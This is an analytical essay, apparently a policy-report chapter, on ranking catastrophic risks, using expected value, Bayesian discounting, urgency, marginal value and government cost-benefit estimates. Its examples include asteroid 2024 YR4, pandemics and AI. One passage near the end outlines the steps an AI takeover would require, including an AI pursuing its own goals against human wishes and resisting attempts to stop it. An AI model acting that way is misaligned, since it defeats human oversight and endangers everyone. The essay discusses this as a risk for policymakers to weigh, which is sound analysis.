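But the chance that one donor makes a difference may be tiny. Tarsney's earlier paper, *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, cites an estimate that $100 billion could lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point. If every dollar were equally effective, a $1 million grant would lower the risk by 1 in 10 million.

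Voters face similar odds. Suppose that one vote has a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding a national election, and that the better government would be worth $1,000 to each of 50 million people. The expected benefit of the vote is then

$50 billion ÷ 10 million = $5,000,

which is a good return on an hour's trouble. One grant to a group working on nuclear disarmament is also very unlikely to be what prevents a war, but few people would call the group's supporters fanatics. Kokotajlo (2018), in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, points out that it is hard to find a rule that excludes mainstream work on the long-term future without also counting against voting, wearing a seatbelt or building safer nuclear reactors.

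It also matters how much spending is assessed at once. At the rate Tarsney cites, a $10 billion government programme would cut the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, or 1 in 1,000, which is not an extreme long shot. That programme is equivalent to 10,000 grants of $1 million, and it would be strange if the whole were reasonable but each grant were fanatical.

The charge of Pascal's mugging does fit some arguments. If someone says that work on extinction should come first even if its chance of success is one in a quadrillion, because the future might contain so many people, the argument depends entirely on the size of the payoff, as the mugger's does. Kokotajlo, who is sympathetic to long-term projects, calls such claims naive while philosophers still disagree about these cases.

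### Discounting a rough estimate

Another way to resist the mugger is to keep expected value but stop taking rough estimates of it literally. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, set out this approach in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). Karnofsky compares a restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars to one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second more, and some ratings sites build this into their scores. BeerAdvocate, for instance, gave every beer ten imaginary reviews at the site's average of 3.66. A beer with three five-star reviews would then score

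(3 × 5 + 10 × 3.66) ÷ 13 = 3.97,

while one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 would score 4.70.

Karnofsky applies the same idea to charity. Before seeing an estimate of how much good a project does, a funder already has some idea of what such projects usually achieve, which statisticians call a prior. If the prior and the errors in the estimate both follow a bell curve, the best combined figure is an average of the two, with each weighted by 1 divided by the square of its standard deviation. (The standard deviation measures how widely values spread around their average.)

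Suppose similar projects usually achieve 1 unit of good per dollar, with a standard deviation of 1, and someone estimates that a new project achieves 100. If the standard deviation of the error in that estimate is 30, the combined figure is

(1 ÷ 1² + 100 ÷ 30²) ÷ (1 ÷ 1² + 1 ÷ 30²) ≈ 1.1.

The estimate has hardly any effect. If the error is only 1, the estimate counts as much as the prior, and the result is about 50.

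People who distrust a high estimate often just divide it by ten and consider that cautious. In the first case, this would give 10, which is still about nine times the formula's result. The formula also reduces the value of the mugger's offer as the promise grows, if the error grows in proportion. If someone claims 1,000 units instead of 100, with an error of 300 instead of 30, the combined figure drops from 1.1 to 1.01.

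This discount is most useful when a funder has seen many similar projects and knows how they turned out. GiveWell found more unwarranted optimism the more closely it examined an estimate of a charity's effectiveness. A funder therefore has reason to doubt a new health charity that claims to be a hundred times better than the rest.

The result depends heavily on the prior, though. Keep the estimate of 100 and the error of 30, but let the standard deviation of the prior grow:

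| Standard deviation of the prior | Combined figure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 11 |
| 100 | 92 |

People disagree about which reference class to use for work on AI takeover. One person may compare it with past predictions of doom, none of which came true, and another with the few inventions that changed the world. Toby Ord, commenting on Karnofsky's article, agreed that estimates need adjusting but denied that a bell curve was the right prior for cases like the mugger's. If a few projects do thousands of times more good than the average, a very high estimate is less surprising and should be discounted less. Karnofsky accepted that reference classes are debatable and preferred to rely partly on intuition, which makes the adjustment difficult for others to check.

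Russell shows that correcting for error can also raise an estimate. Suppose that half of all muggers have a 1 in 10¹⁶ chance of being honest, the other half have a 1 in 10²⁰ chance, and Pascal can't tell them apart. The average chance is about 1 in 2 × 10¹⁶. Pascal should therefore halve his estimate if he guesses that he has met the more honest kind, but multiply it by about 5,000 if he guesses the less honest kind. So uncertainty is not a general reason to round small probabilities down to zero.

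Even honest researchers' guesses may be too high on average. Suppose they are equally likely to put a probability ten times too high, ten times too low or exactly right. If the true figure is 1 in 1,000, their guesses will be 1 in 100, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, which average 3.7 in 1,000. An expected value based on that average would be nearly four times the true one, even though overestimates and underestimates are equally likely.

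### How long a benefit lasts

Even if a funder knew how much a grant would reduce the risk of extinction, it would be hard to say how long the benefit would last. Tarsney models this problem in an earlier paper, using the example of a charity with $1 million. The charity could spend the money on public health in poor countries, which would provide about 10,000 years of healthy life, or on pandemic research, which might help humanity survive the next thousand years.

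Tarsney chooses deliberately pessimistic figures for the research. If all of humanity worked on nothing else for a thousand years, the chance of survival would rise by only one percentage point. A million dollars buys about 2 trillionths of that labour, so the grant raises the chance by

0.01 × 2 × 10⁻¹² = 2 × 10⁻¹⁴.

The benefit lasts until some later event makes it irrelevant. A new catastrophe might destroy civilisation anyway, or, if humanity had died out, another intelligent species might have taken its place. If such events happen at a rate of r per year, the benefit lasts 1 ÷ r years on average. If people stay on Earth and together enjoy 6 billion years of healthy life every year, the expected value of the grant is about

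2 × 10⁻¹⁴ × 6 × 10⁹ ÷ r = 0.00012 ÷ r

years of healthy life. That exceeds the 10,000 years from the health grant only if r is below about 1 in 80 million per year. This is a very demanding condition, nearly a hundred times lower than the strictest limit that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues found for natural extinction.

The result changes if humanity settles other stars. Tarsney assumes settlers spread at a tenth of the speed of light, so the volume they occupy grows with the cube of time. The research then does more good than the health grant if r is below 0.000135 a year, or about 1.3% per century.

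Less pessimistic figures also make a large difference. If $1 million reduced the risk by 1 in 10 billion, and the Earth of the far future contained a hundred times as much well-being as today's, the research would be the better choice even without space travel, as long as r stayed below 0.6% a year. Changing these two guesses raises the threshold to 500,000 times its earlier value.

Nobody knows r, but averaging over its possible values favours the research because a very safe future would be so valuable. In the space model, a rate of 1 in 100 million per year means the research does about 450 billion times as much good as the health grant. Someone who gave that scenario only a one in a million chance would still calculate that the research does 450,000 times as much good. Tarsney concludes that the case for working on the far future is strong for anyone who simply maximises expected value,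 but that it may depend on tiny probabilities of enormous benefits.

However, the model leaves out the first thousand years. Research on pandemics could also save people who are alive now, and a funder can count those lives without assuming anything about r or humanity's future in space.

### The precautionary principle

Governments have their own rule for dangers they do not understand well, the precautionary principle, which entered international policy largely through environmental law. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at the 1992 Earth Summit, says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Stronger versions of the principle require anyone introducing a new technology to show first that it is safe.

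The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong versions of the precautionary principle give no guidance, because precautions carry risks too. A country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal. A regulator that demands more tests of a new medicine protects some patients from side effects, but others die waiting for it. If the principle forbids every action that might cause serious harm, it forbids both approving the medicine and delaying it. Sunstein thinks people fail to notice this because they look only at the danger already on their minds.

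The objection applies to several of the threats a ministry would rank. Experiments on dangerous germs might produce a vaccine or start an outbreak. Restrictions on AI might prevent a disaster, but they might also delay useful medicines or let a less careful country take the lead. The objection mostly doesn't apply to the mild Rio version, which calls only for cost-effective measures, but people still have to work out which measures those are. Sunstein also accepts special precautions against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, if governments consider what the precautions cost and what new dangers they create.

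### A lower bar for the worst outcomes

Price (2024), a philosopher, defends a narrower rule in *Big bang, low bar*: the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. The paper responds to a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that dismissed talk of extinction from AI.

Price argues that the standard of evidence should depend on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Emergency rooms admit many patients who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because sending home someone who is having one would be far worse. Criminal courts make the opposite choice, letting some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Wrongly dismissing the danger of extinction would be much worse than wrongly acting on it, so Price thinks those who want to dismiss it need stronger evidence than those who want to act.

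Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. The evening before its launch in January 1986, engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the rubber seals in its booster rockets, warned that the seals might fail in the cold. Thiokol's managers at first recommended a delay but gave in when NASA officials objected. The seals failed and seven people died. NASA's managers had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of losing a shuttle, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. Thiokol's engineers had few past launches to learn from, so their warning also rested partly on judgement.

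Price admits that the comparison with AI is imperfect. Thiokol's engineers had designed the part they were worried about and were predicting what it would do the next morning. Researchers who worry about AI takeover are talking about systems that do not exist yet, and other researchers with similar expertise disagree with them. The worried researchers' expertise still separates them from Pascal's mugger, who offers no reason to believe him. Price accepts that the mugger is a fair objection to the rule in general, but replies that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

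Price suggests commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident per 10 million flights as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk. The superforecasters' estimate of a 0.38% chance of extinction from AI is 38,000 times as high. But a government that adopts a standard for acceptable risk still needs another way to decide how much to spend on meeting it.

A rough calculation shows how the required probability depends on the cost of acting. If a measure costs C, has a chance s of preventing a loss L, and the danger has probability p, the measure is worth taking when

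p × s × L > C.

If extinction killed 8 billion people and each life were valued at $2 million, as in Posner's calculation for asteroids, the loss would be $16 quadrillion, without counting future generations. A $10 million research programme with a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to a solution would be worthwhile if the probability of extinction were above 1 in 1.6 million. Both the superforecasters and the AI specialists put it far higher. A restriction on AI that cost the world $10 trillion and had a 1 in 10 chance of working would be worthwhile only if the probability were above about 0.6%. The specialists' estimate of 3% would justify it, but the superforecasters' 0.38% would not.

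The costs and chances of success are invented, but they show why Price's argument supports research much more strongly than large sacrifices. Research costs little compared with the potential losses, so a government can fund it without first deciding which forecasters to believe. A restriction that requires large sacrifices needs better evidence, both that the danger is real and that the restriction would reduce it.

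The argument also doesn't justify unlimited spending on any one danger. Engineered pandemics, nuclear war and AI all meet a standard this low, and a ministry cannot give its whole budget to each of them. Price acknowledges that time and money are limited and recommends that people working on the immediate and long-term risks of AI cooperate, but gives no rule for dividing these resources.

Investigation is also most valuable when its results could change what people do. Asteroid surveys lowered the estimated danger at little cost, and research on AI takeover deserves money for the same reason if it can produce tests that distinguish dangerous systems from safe ones. Another poll asking people for their probability of doom would also be cheap, but it would probably not change the ministry's decisions.

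## Urgency and the cost of waiting

Studying a threat before acting on it takes time, and the price of that time varies enormously from one threat to another. Urgency is how much is lost by acting later instead of now:

urgency = expected loss if people act later − expected loss if they act now.

A threat can be likely without being urgent. If a dam will probably fail in thirty years and engineers need one year to repair it, they can work on something else first.

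Urgency depends on four factors. A risk is more urgent if the disaster could happen during the delay, if the response would take a long time to prepare, or if harm could build up or become impossible to undo while people wait. It is less urgent if people would learn more by waiting, since better knowledge lets them get more from the same money. If they would learn enough to outweigh the other three factors, urgency is negative and waiting is the better choice.

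### A less likely threat that is more urgent

Suppose a ministry is preparing for a flood and an epidemic, either of which would kill a million people. It can afford one project this decade and one the next. Flood barriers would halve the risk of the flood as soon as the ministry paid for them. A vaccine would halve the risk of the epidemic, but scientists would need a decade to develop it.

| | Flood | Epidemic |
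|---|---|---|
| Chance this decade | 1% | 0% |
| Chance next decade | 20% | 5% |
| Expected lives saved by starting now | 105,000 | 25,000 |
| Expected lives saved by starting next decade | 100,000 | 0 |
| Urgency | 5,000 | 25,000 |

The flood is about four times as likely as the epidemic, but the vaccine is five times as urgent as the barriers. If the ministry starts with the vaccine and builds the barriers afterwards, it saves 125,000 lives on average. If it builds the barriers first, it saves 105,000, because the vaccine comes too late to help anyone.

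If ten more years of research would show engineers how to build barriers that remove 60% of the risk instead of 50%, waiting would save 120,000 people from the flood, 15,000 more than building at once. Waiting a decade for research would not help with the epidemic, because work on the vaccine has to start before the results come in.

Urgency only determines which project should come first, though. A ministry that could afford just one project in the twenty years should build the barriers, because they save four times as many people as the vaccine.

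### What waiting costs in three cases

In early 2025, astronomers had to decide how long to wait. A telescope in Chile had first observed the asteroid 2024 YR4, about 60 metres across, on 27 December 2024. By late January the chance that it would hit the Earth on 22 December 2032 had passed 1%, the level at which the International Asteroid Warning Network issues a notice, according to IAWN's *2024 YR4* (2026). The chance peaked at 3.1% on 18 February, which Smithsonian Magazine's *Chance of Asteroid Strike in 2032 Drops Sharply After Record-Setting Rise* calls the highest figure NASA had ever recorded for an object of that size or larger. It fell to 1.5% the next day and to 0.28% soon afterwards.

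The estimate rose because new observations narrowed down where the asteroid could be, not because the danger was growing. If early observations leave 100 equally likely positions for the asteroid on the day in question, and the Earth is in one of them, the chance of an impact is 1%. If new observations rule out 68 of the other positions, the chance rises to 1 in 32, or 3.1%. If later observations rule out the Earth's position, it drops to zero.

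The Moon remained a possible target for another year, with a 4.3% chance of a hit. NASA ruled out a hit using images the Webb space telescope took on 18 and 26 February 2026. The Associated Press's *No chance asteroid will slam into the moon in 2032, NASA says* (2026) gives the expected miss distance as 21,200 kilometres.

Waiting carried little risk because asteroid 2024 YR4 could not arrive before 2032 and the telescopes were already running. A longer wait might have been riskier. NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) notes that the asteroid would be too faint to observe from about April 2025 until June 2028. If the chance of impact had still been 3% in April and nobody had acted until the asteroid was visible again, engineers would have had four and a half years to build a spacecraft and push the asteroid off course.

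Carbon dioxide is much less forgiving. A large part of each year's emissions stays in the air for centuries, on top of what earlier years left there. The IPCC's best estimate is that a trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the planet by 0.45°C, and people emit roughly 40 billion tonnes a year. Ten more years at that rate therefore add about

0.45 × 0.4 = 0.18°C.

Later cuts in emissions can prevent further warming but can't reverse the warming that has already happened. Machines were removing 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year, which is one four-millionth of what people emit.

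Governments would also learn slowly by waiting. Scientists published a range for climate sensitivity in 1979, and the IPCC replaced it with the present, narrower one only in 2021. In those 42 years, people emitted more than a trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide.

For pandemics, nearly all the urgency comes from lead time. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) gives a future pandemic a 5 to 25% chance of starting within five years. The Lancet group's estimate of 2.6% a year works out at 12% over five years, which is inside that range. Scientists developed COVID-19 vaccines faster than any before them, but regulators did not approve the first widely tested ones until about eleven months after the virus's genome became public. If infections double every week, 1,000 cases become a million in ten weeks. Anything that will help in those ten weeks has to exist already,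 including masks, trained staff and factories that can switch to a new vaccine.

Nobody can know in advance which germ to prepare for, so some work has to wait for the outbreak. The British government therefore keeps national stockpiles and expert response teams to deal with consequences that many emergencies share. Stocks expire, so it has to keep paying to replace them even if no pandemic comes.

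### Which work to do first

Similar reasoning applies to dangers that may be decades away. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord's main argument for delay is what he calls nearsightedness. The further off a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take or how to deal with it. Someone might spend ten years making one kind of AI safer, only to find that a different danger mattered more or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway. Ord thought specific research done in 2014 could well have less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later.

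Other work is more valuable when done early. A movement heading in the wrong direction wastes less effort if it finds out soon, and early training is useful for more years of a career. Ord guessed that an hour spent recruiting people could eventually produce a hundred hours of work, though a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or fall apart. Some research also has to happen in sequence, so adding staff at the last minute can't replace an early start. Ord was least certain how much this last effect mattered.

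He concluded that the next decade should be spent mainly on direction, skills and growth, and that most research on specific risks should come afterwards. He made an exception for early research that would show whether a risk was credible or bring in mainstream scientists.

That advice relied on a forecast from a survey of 174 experts, whose median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040. In *Broad Timelines*, from March 2026, Ord's own median date is 2038 for AI that could take over the world if its goals conflicted with human ones and that doubles the speed of scientific and technological progress. The definitions differ, but the expected date has hardly changed, and twelve of the years before it have passed. The decade that Ord set aside for growth and direction is over, so his argument now favours much more research on specific risks.

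Ord's 80% range for the arrival of transformative AI runs from 3 years to 100, which is too wide to plan around a single date. *Broad Timelines* uses the example of a book that needs about five years to have influence. Ord sees a 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI within that time, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. He thinks governments do too little to prepare for an early arrival, while people already working on AI risk may neglect projects that need five years or more. But he also thinks AI safety work is more neglected now than it will be later, which makes a unit of direct work more valuable today.

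### Saving the money for later

A funder can also delay by investing. At a return of 5% a year, $1,000 becomes about $17 million in 200 years (80,000 Hours, *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’*). *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (Trammell, 2021) models funders who support the same cause but differ in how much they discount the future. In the simplest versions of the model, patient funders spend nothing at first and impatient ones spend nothing later. Impatient funders already spend more on the present than a patient funder would choose, so the patient funder's money does more good after the impatient funders' money has run out.

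The strategy of waiting fails if the best opportunities are available now. Derek Parfit believed that "we live during the hinge of history", and MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, describes two ways this could be true. Humanity might be passing through a short period of unusual danger, or it might be about to build technology that lets whoever controls it make their values permanent. MacAskill measures a time's influence by how much good someone could expect to do by spending a given sum then, and he thought it quite unlikely that the present was the most influential time ever. He reasons that if a vast number of people are still to come, very few people can be the most influential, and that later generations will probably know more about science and ethics.

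He illustrates the value of knowledge with a funder who has a 60% chance of choosing the right project, worth 1 unit of good. The funder should hand the money to a successor who has an 80% chance, and should be willing to give up as much as 0.2 units to do so.

MacAskill has since partly changed his mind. By 2025 he thought humanity was entering one of its most critical periods, and an interview that year with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, has a section headed "Will was wrong(ish) on AI timelines and hinge of history".

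A funder doesn't need to know whether this is the most influential time in history, because the only relevant comparison is with the date when the savings would be spent. Over 200 years money grows about 17,000-fold, so today's opportunities would have to be 17,000 times as good as the later ones to justify spending now. Over the twelve years to Ord's median date it grows only 1.8-fold. There is also an even chance that AI arrives before then, and money meant for preventing a takeover would be useless afterwards. A dollar saved until 2038 is therefore worth about

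1.8 × 0.5 = 0.9

dollars spent today, even if research needed no lead time at all. Saving for a century may be sensible for someone who cares about distant generations in general, but it is a poor plan for dealing with AI takeover unless transformative AI is much further away than Ord expects.

Patient philanthropy is also doubtful as a way of helping the poor. In *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, Bouchard (2025) imagines giving poor people cash that they could invest themselves at 7% a year. If they would rather spend it on food or a roof, their choice is good evidence that they need the money more now than later.

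### How the time horizon sets official rankings

Official risk lists usually cover a fixed number of years, and that number can matter more than any other part of the method. For its *Global Risks Report 2026*, the World Economic Forum asked more than 1,300 experts to rate the severity of 33 risks over the next two years and the next ten.

| Risk | Rank over two years | Rank over ten years |
|---|---|---|
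| Geoeconomic confrontation (such as sanctions and trade wars) | 1 | 19 |
| Misinformation and disinformation | 2 | 4 |
| Extreme weather | 4 | 1 |
| Inequality | 7 | 7 |
| Critical change to Earth systems | 24 | 3 |
| Loss of biodiversity | 26 | 2 |
| Adverse outcomes of AI | 30 | 5 |

AI climbs 25 places, the sharpest rise of any risk. The Forum suggests that AI may rank low on the two-year list because respondents see its harms as relatively distant, or because they count them under other headings, such as misinformation and war. The same survey gives some support to the second explanation, since AI came eighth when respondents had to pick the one risk most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026.

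Neither list measures urgency. The species missing in 2036 will have died out in the years before, and nobody can bring them back, so biodiversity cannot wait, though someone who reads only the two-year ranking could conclude that it can. Rankings over a short horizon are least reliable for threats with long lead times, for which an early start matters most.

The British government's *National Risk Register 2026*, published in July for emergency planners, deliberately uses short horizons. It scores each of 87 risks from 1 to 5 for likelihood and again for impact. The government assesses malicious threats such as cyberattacks over two years, because they change quickly, and other risks over five. In *Climate Change* (2025), a written answer to a question about climate tipping points, the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis said the register is for sudden events likely to occur within two to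 five years.

This scheme is poorly suited to ranking extinction risks. A danger with a 1% chance of happening in a century has about a 0.05% chance of happening in five years, which puts it in the lowest likelihood band (below 0.2%). The impact score stops at 5, which a severe pandemic already gets, so an event that killed everyone would score no higher.

The UK government puts slower problems in a separate document, the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025, which covers 26 risks, including climate change, antimicrobial resistance and AI. Officials described possible futures for these risks instead of giving them ordinary probability scores, and included exercises that look 20 years ahead. That is reasonable for a continuing process like climate change, which has no single date. But the two documents share no common scale, so a minister can't use them to compare AI with a pandemic.

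The chapter on AI discusses bias, fraud, job losses, cyberattacks and bioweapons but not loss of control. Loss of control is on a third list, the AI risk register kept by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, according to another written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (Jarvis, 2026). Other British officials are planning for rapid change. *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (Global Government Forum, 2026) describes official scenarios for the next four years that range from a slowdown in AI progress to a take-off.

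### Whether AI is still distant

The Forum's experts answered their survey before January 2026, and "distant" describes AI less accurately now. The clearest change is in computer security. In July the British government said that advanced AI had increased the speed and scale of cyberattacks, according to MLex's *AI, cybersecurity at center of UK resilience plan* (2026). The UK government's guide to the risk register, from the same month, explains that AI can automate the launch of attacks, which lets less skilled people carry them out.

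Opinions about what AI can already do have also shifted. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord mentions a February 2026 piece in *Nature* arguing that the most advanced existing systems should count as artificial general intelligence. Ord uses a somewhat higher standard but agrees the question is now debatable.

Forecast dates for artificial general intelligence have also moved closer. Ord reports that the average forecast on Metaculus went from about 50 years away to about 5 within a five-year period. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027* and one of the best-known believers in an early arrival, has a median of 2030 for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all mental work, but he gives a 10% chance that it takes more than 25 years. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI who is known for expecting slow progress, has a median of 2045 for the full automation of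 remote work, which is still within the working life of a civil servant hired today.

In the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord says that artificial general intelligence could easily be more than a decade away, and that AI systems improving themselves will probably not set off an explosive rise in intelligence. He still wants governments to prepare now, partly because he sees a serious chance that such a rise will happen.

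Experts already expect severe harm within a few years. In the MIT survey, which *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes in full, dangerous capabilities were among the most likely sources of the most severe harms over the next five years, though these harms include disasters far smaller than extinction.

Attackers have used AI to mount cyberattacks faster and on a larger scale. For an AI takeover to cause extinction, an AI system would have to pursue its own goals against human wishes, keep doing so despite attempts to stop it, gain enough power to win, and then kill everyone or leave them to die. Nobody has observed any of these steps. AI's usefulness to hackers makes it easier to imagine an AI system gaining that much power, but it is weak evidence that one would pursue its own goals against human wishes.

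The new evidence therefore changes the urgency of work on AI takeover more than it changes the probability of a takeover. If researchers need five years to develop a reliable way of controlling advanced AI, a programme that starts now has a 1 in 5 chance of finishing too late on Ord's dates. One that starts in five years would finish around 2036, shortly before Ord's median date, so its chance of finishing too late would be a little under a half. Waiting would roughly double the chance of being too late whether the danger from such AI is 10% or 0.1%, but the expected number of lives lost through the delay would be a hundred times smaller at 0.1%.

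## What extra effort achieves

Starting early on a threat helps only if the work is effective. Marginal value is the good done by the next unit of money or work, and it can be greater for a modest problem than for a huge one. If governments already spend billions of dollars a year on a disease, they have probably paid for the cheapest ways of preventing it. Another million may make hardly any difference there, but it could double the budget of a field with five researchers.

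### Scale, tractability and neglectedness

Funders who can't measure marginal value directly often estimate it from how large a problem is, how easily people make progress on it and how little others are already doing. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* warns that scoring these factors informally can count the same thing twice. For example, a field may look easy because nobody has done the easy work yet. A funder who then scores it high on both tractability and neglectedness has counted its neglect twice.

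Exact definitions avoid this:

- scale = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved
- tractability = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollars

When the three are multiplied, the percentages cancel and leave good done ÷ extra dollars, which is marginal value.

Suppose a disease costs the world 10 million healthy years a year, so that solving 1% of the problem saves 100,000. A 1% increase in resources solves 0.1% of it, and the world now spends $100 million, so an extra $1 million is a 1% increase. The extra million then saves

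100,000 × 0.1 × 1 = 10,000 healthy years,

at $100 each.

Tractability is usually the hardest of the three factors to estimate. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* defines it as the share of a problem that doubling the resources would solve. That share might be 10 to 100% where progress is easy and 1% where it is slow. Anyone who knew all three ratios exactly would already know the marginal value, so the framework is mainly useful when people can only guess at the ratios.

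The calculation gets simpler if returns are logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of resources does the same amount of good. Let L be the expected loss from a problem, R the resources already spent on it and k a constant for its tractability. The total good done is then k × L × ln R, plus a constant, and the value of the next dollar is the slope of that curve:

marginal value = k × L ÷ R.

If two problems are equally tractable, the value of an extra dollar spent on each is proportional to its scale divided by its current spending. Suppose risk A has an expected loss of 10 and spending of 10, and risk B has an expected loss of 1 and spending of 0.1. The ratio is 1 for A and 10 for B, so the next dollar does ten times as much good on B, even though A is ten times as large.

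B loses this advantage once spending on it reaches 1, because the two ratios are then equal. A ministry dividing a whole budget should give A ten times as much as B. The same reasoning may explain why the superforecasters ranked AI first for extra money but nuclear war first for a whole budget.

In *Areas of endeavour*, Cotton-Barratt explains why returns might be logarithmic. A research field might have ten problems that cost $1 million each to solve, ten that cost $10 million each and ten that cost $100 million each, all equally valuable. If researchers start with the easiest, the first ten solutions cost $10 million in total, the next ten $100 million and the last ten $1 billion. Each group after the first does as much good as the one before it but costs ten times as much.

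The pattern is roughly the same whether researchers choose their problems perfectly or know nothing about them in advance. In one of Cotton-Barratt's simulations of the second case, marginal value fell to about a quarter when total spending rose from 200 to 1,000 units, compared with a fifth under logarithmic returns.

### Where the rule breaks down

If nobody spends anything on a problem, the formula divides by zero and implies that the first dollar is infinitely valuable, which can't be right. Cotton-Barratt warns that the approximation can fail near the beginning or end of a field. When a new disease appears, raising the vaccine budget from $1 million to $2 million achieves almost nothing by itself, because making and delivering billions of doses costs billions of dollars. Raising it from $10 billion to $20 billion might achieve a great deal.

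Returns can also jump if one discovery matters far more than the rest. That may be true of AI takeover, if a single reliable way of controlling advanced AI would remove most of the danger. Even then, the rule may describe the chance of success fairly well, because if nobody knows how hard the discovery is, each doubling of effort may add about the same amount to the chance of making it.

A problem may be neglected because nothing works against it. Preventing supervolcanic eruptions is neglected for this reason, and its k is close to zero.

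It is often harder to tell why a problem is neglected. When the MacArthur Foundation stopped funding work on nuclear peace, the field's funding fell to about 55% of its previous level. Under the logarithmic rule, that makes the next dollar about 1.8 times as valuable (1 ÷ 0.55). This is a good reason for other funders to step in if the foundation left because its interests had changed. If it left because its grants were achieving little, they should also lower their estimate of tractability.

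### What asteroid defence buys

Jason Matheny (2007), in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, skipped the three factors and estimated cost-effectiveness directly. Matheny assumed that a $20 billion system for finding and deflecting asteroids would halve a 1 in 1 million chance of extinction over the next century. If 10 billion people would otherwise live on Earth for another 1.6 million years, the system saves

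10¹⁰ × 1.6 million × 0.0000005 = 8 billion years of life,

at $2.50 each. If humanity would die out after 1,000 years anyway, the cost rises to $4,000.

Both figures depend on counting future generations. If only people now alive are counted, with 320 billion healthy years ahead of them, the system saves 160,000 years at $125,000 each, which is expensive even by American health care standards. Astronomers have since found most of the largest asteroids, so another $20 billion would now reduce the risk much less than Matheny assumed.

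Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, asks what value of life would justify the money the United States has spent on reducing the risk from large impacts. Chevalier generously puts the cost at $3 billion and guesses that it halved the risk to Americans, which saves about 4,000 lives on average over ten years. That implies a value of about $0.75 million per life, a tenth of Chevalier's benchmark of $7.5 million. Unlike Posner's ratio of spending to loss, this method accounts for how much the spending reduced the risk.

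Chevalier's estimate of the risk includes a 1 in 700,000 yearly chance of an impact that might end civilisation. That figure does not account for the large asteroids astronomers have already found and ruled out as threats. Reducing that part of the risk by 95% raises the implied value of a life to about $1.6 million. Spending still looks low, but less strikingly so. The value put on a life also matters for new projects. In Darden School of Business' *Evaluating investments in asteroid detection*, it mattered more than any other input when researchers compared ways of finding asteroids.

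### What governments should pay

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations count for nothing. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. They combine Ord's estimates for AI (10%), full-scale nuclear war (5%) and engineered pandemics (3%) to get a 17% risk over a century, or 1.85% over a decade. These figures give the average American about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

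They propose a package of measures for the United States that would cost less than $400 billion over the decade. Nearly all the money would go on pandemics, including protective equipment, prototype vaccines and a national system for detecting new germs. Nuclear and AI measures would cost up to about $10 billion each. Shulman and Thornley assume that the package would lower the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save 181,500 American lives on average. They value each life at $7 million, the low end of the range that the U.S. Department of Transportation uses, and discount the total by 7% a year for ten years:

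181,500 × $7 million ÷ 1.07¹⁰ = $646 billion.

About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive. Those benefits alone are worth about $517 billion, more than the package costs.

Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 points is more realistic. The benefit of that reduction is over $8 trillion, assuming a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate. The table also shows what happens if the package reduces the risk by only a tenth as much.

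| Assumptions | Reduction in risk | Benefit | Benefit per dollar spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.1 points | $646 billion | 1.6 |
| Cautious, a tenth of the effect | 0.01 points | $65 billion | 0.16 |
| Favourable | 0.5 points | $8,050 billion | 20 |
| Favourable, a tenth of the effect | 0.05 points | $805 billion | 2 |

The favourable case still holds after the cut, but the cautious one does not. Cutting the value of a life tenfold would have the same effect, as would cutting the original 1.85% risk tenfold if the package removes a fixed share of the risk.

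The reduction of 0.1 percentage points is the weakest input. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine 1,000 worlds that fit the present evidence, and to agree that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of them. That is plausible if the risk is 1.85%, because the package would have to remove only about a twentieth of it. The superforecasters' estimates for 2100 imply that the risk of 5 billion deaths is between 0.13% and 1.2% per decade. At the low end, the package would have to remove more than three-quarters of the risk.

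Treating the measures as a single package also hides large differences between them. On the cautious valuation, a $10 billion AI programme would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by 1 in 65,000. The pandemic measures cost about $300 billion, so they would have to reduce risk by thirty times as much to break even. Someone who doubts the case for the whole package might still accept its cheapest parts.

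The evidence is much firmer for a proven health programme such as providing bed nets against malaria. GiveWell has estimated that about $5,000 spent on nets saves a life. In randomised trials, roughly five or six fewer children died each year for every 1,000 protected. Charities can also check whether families received the nets and still use them.

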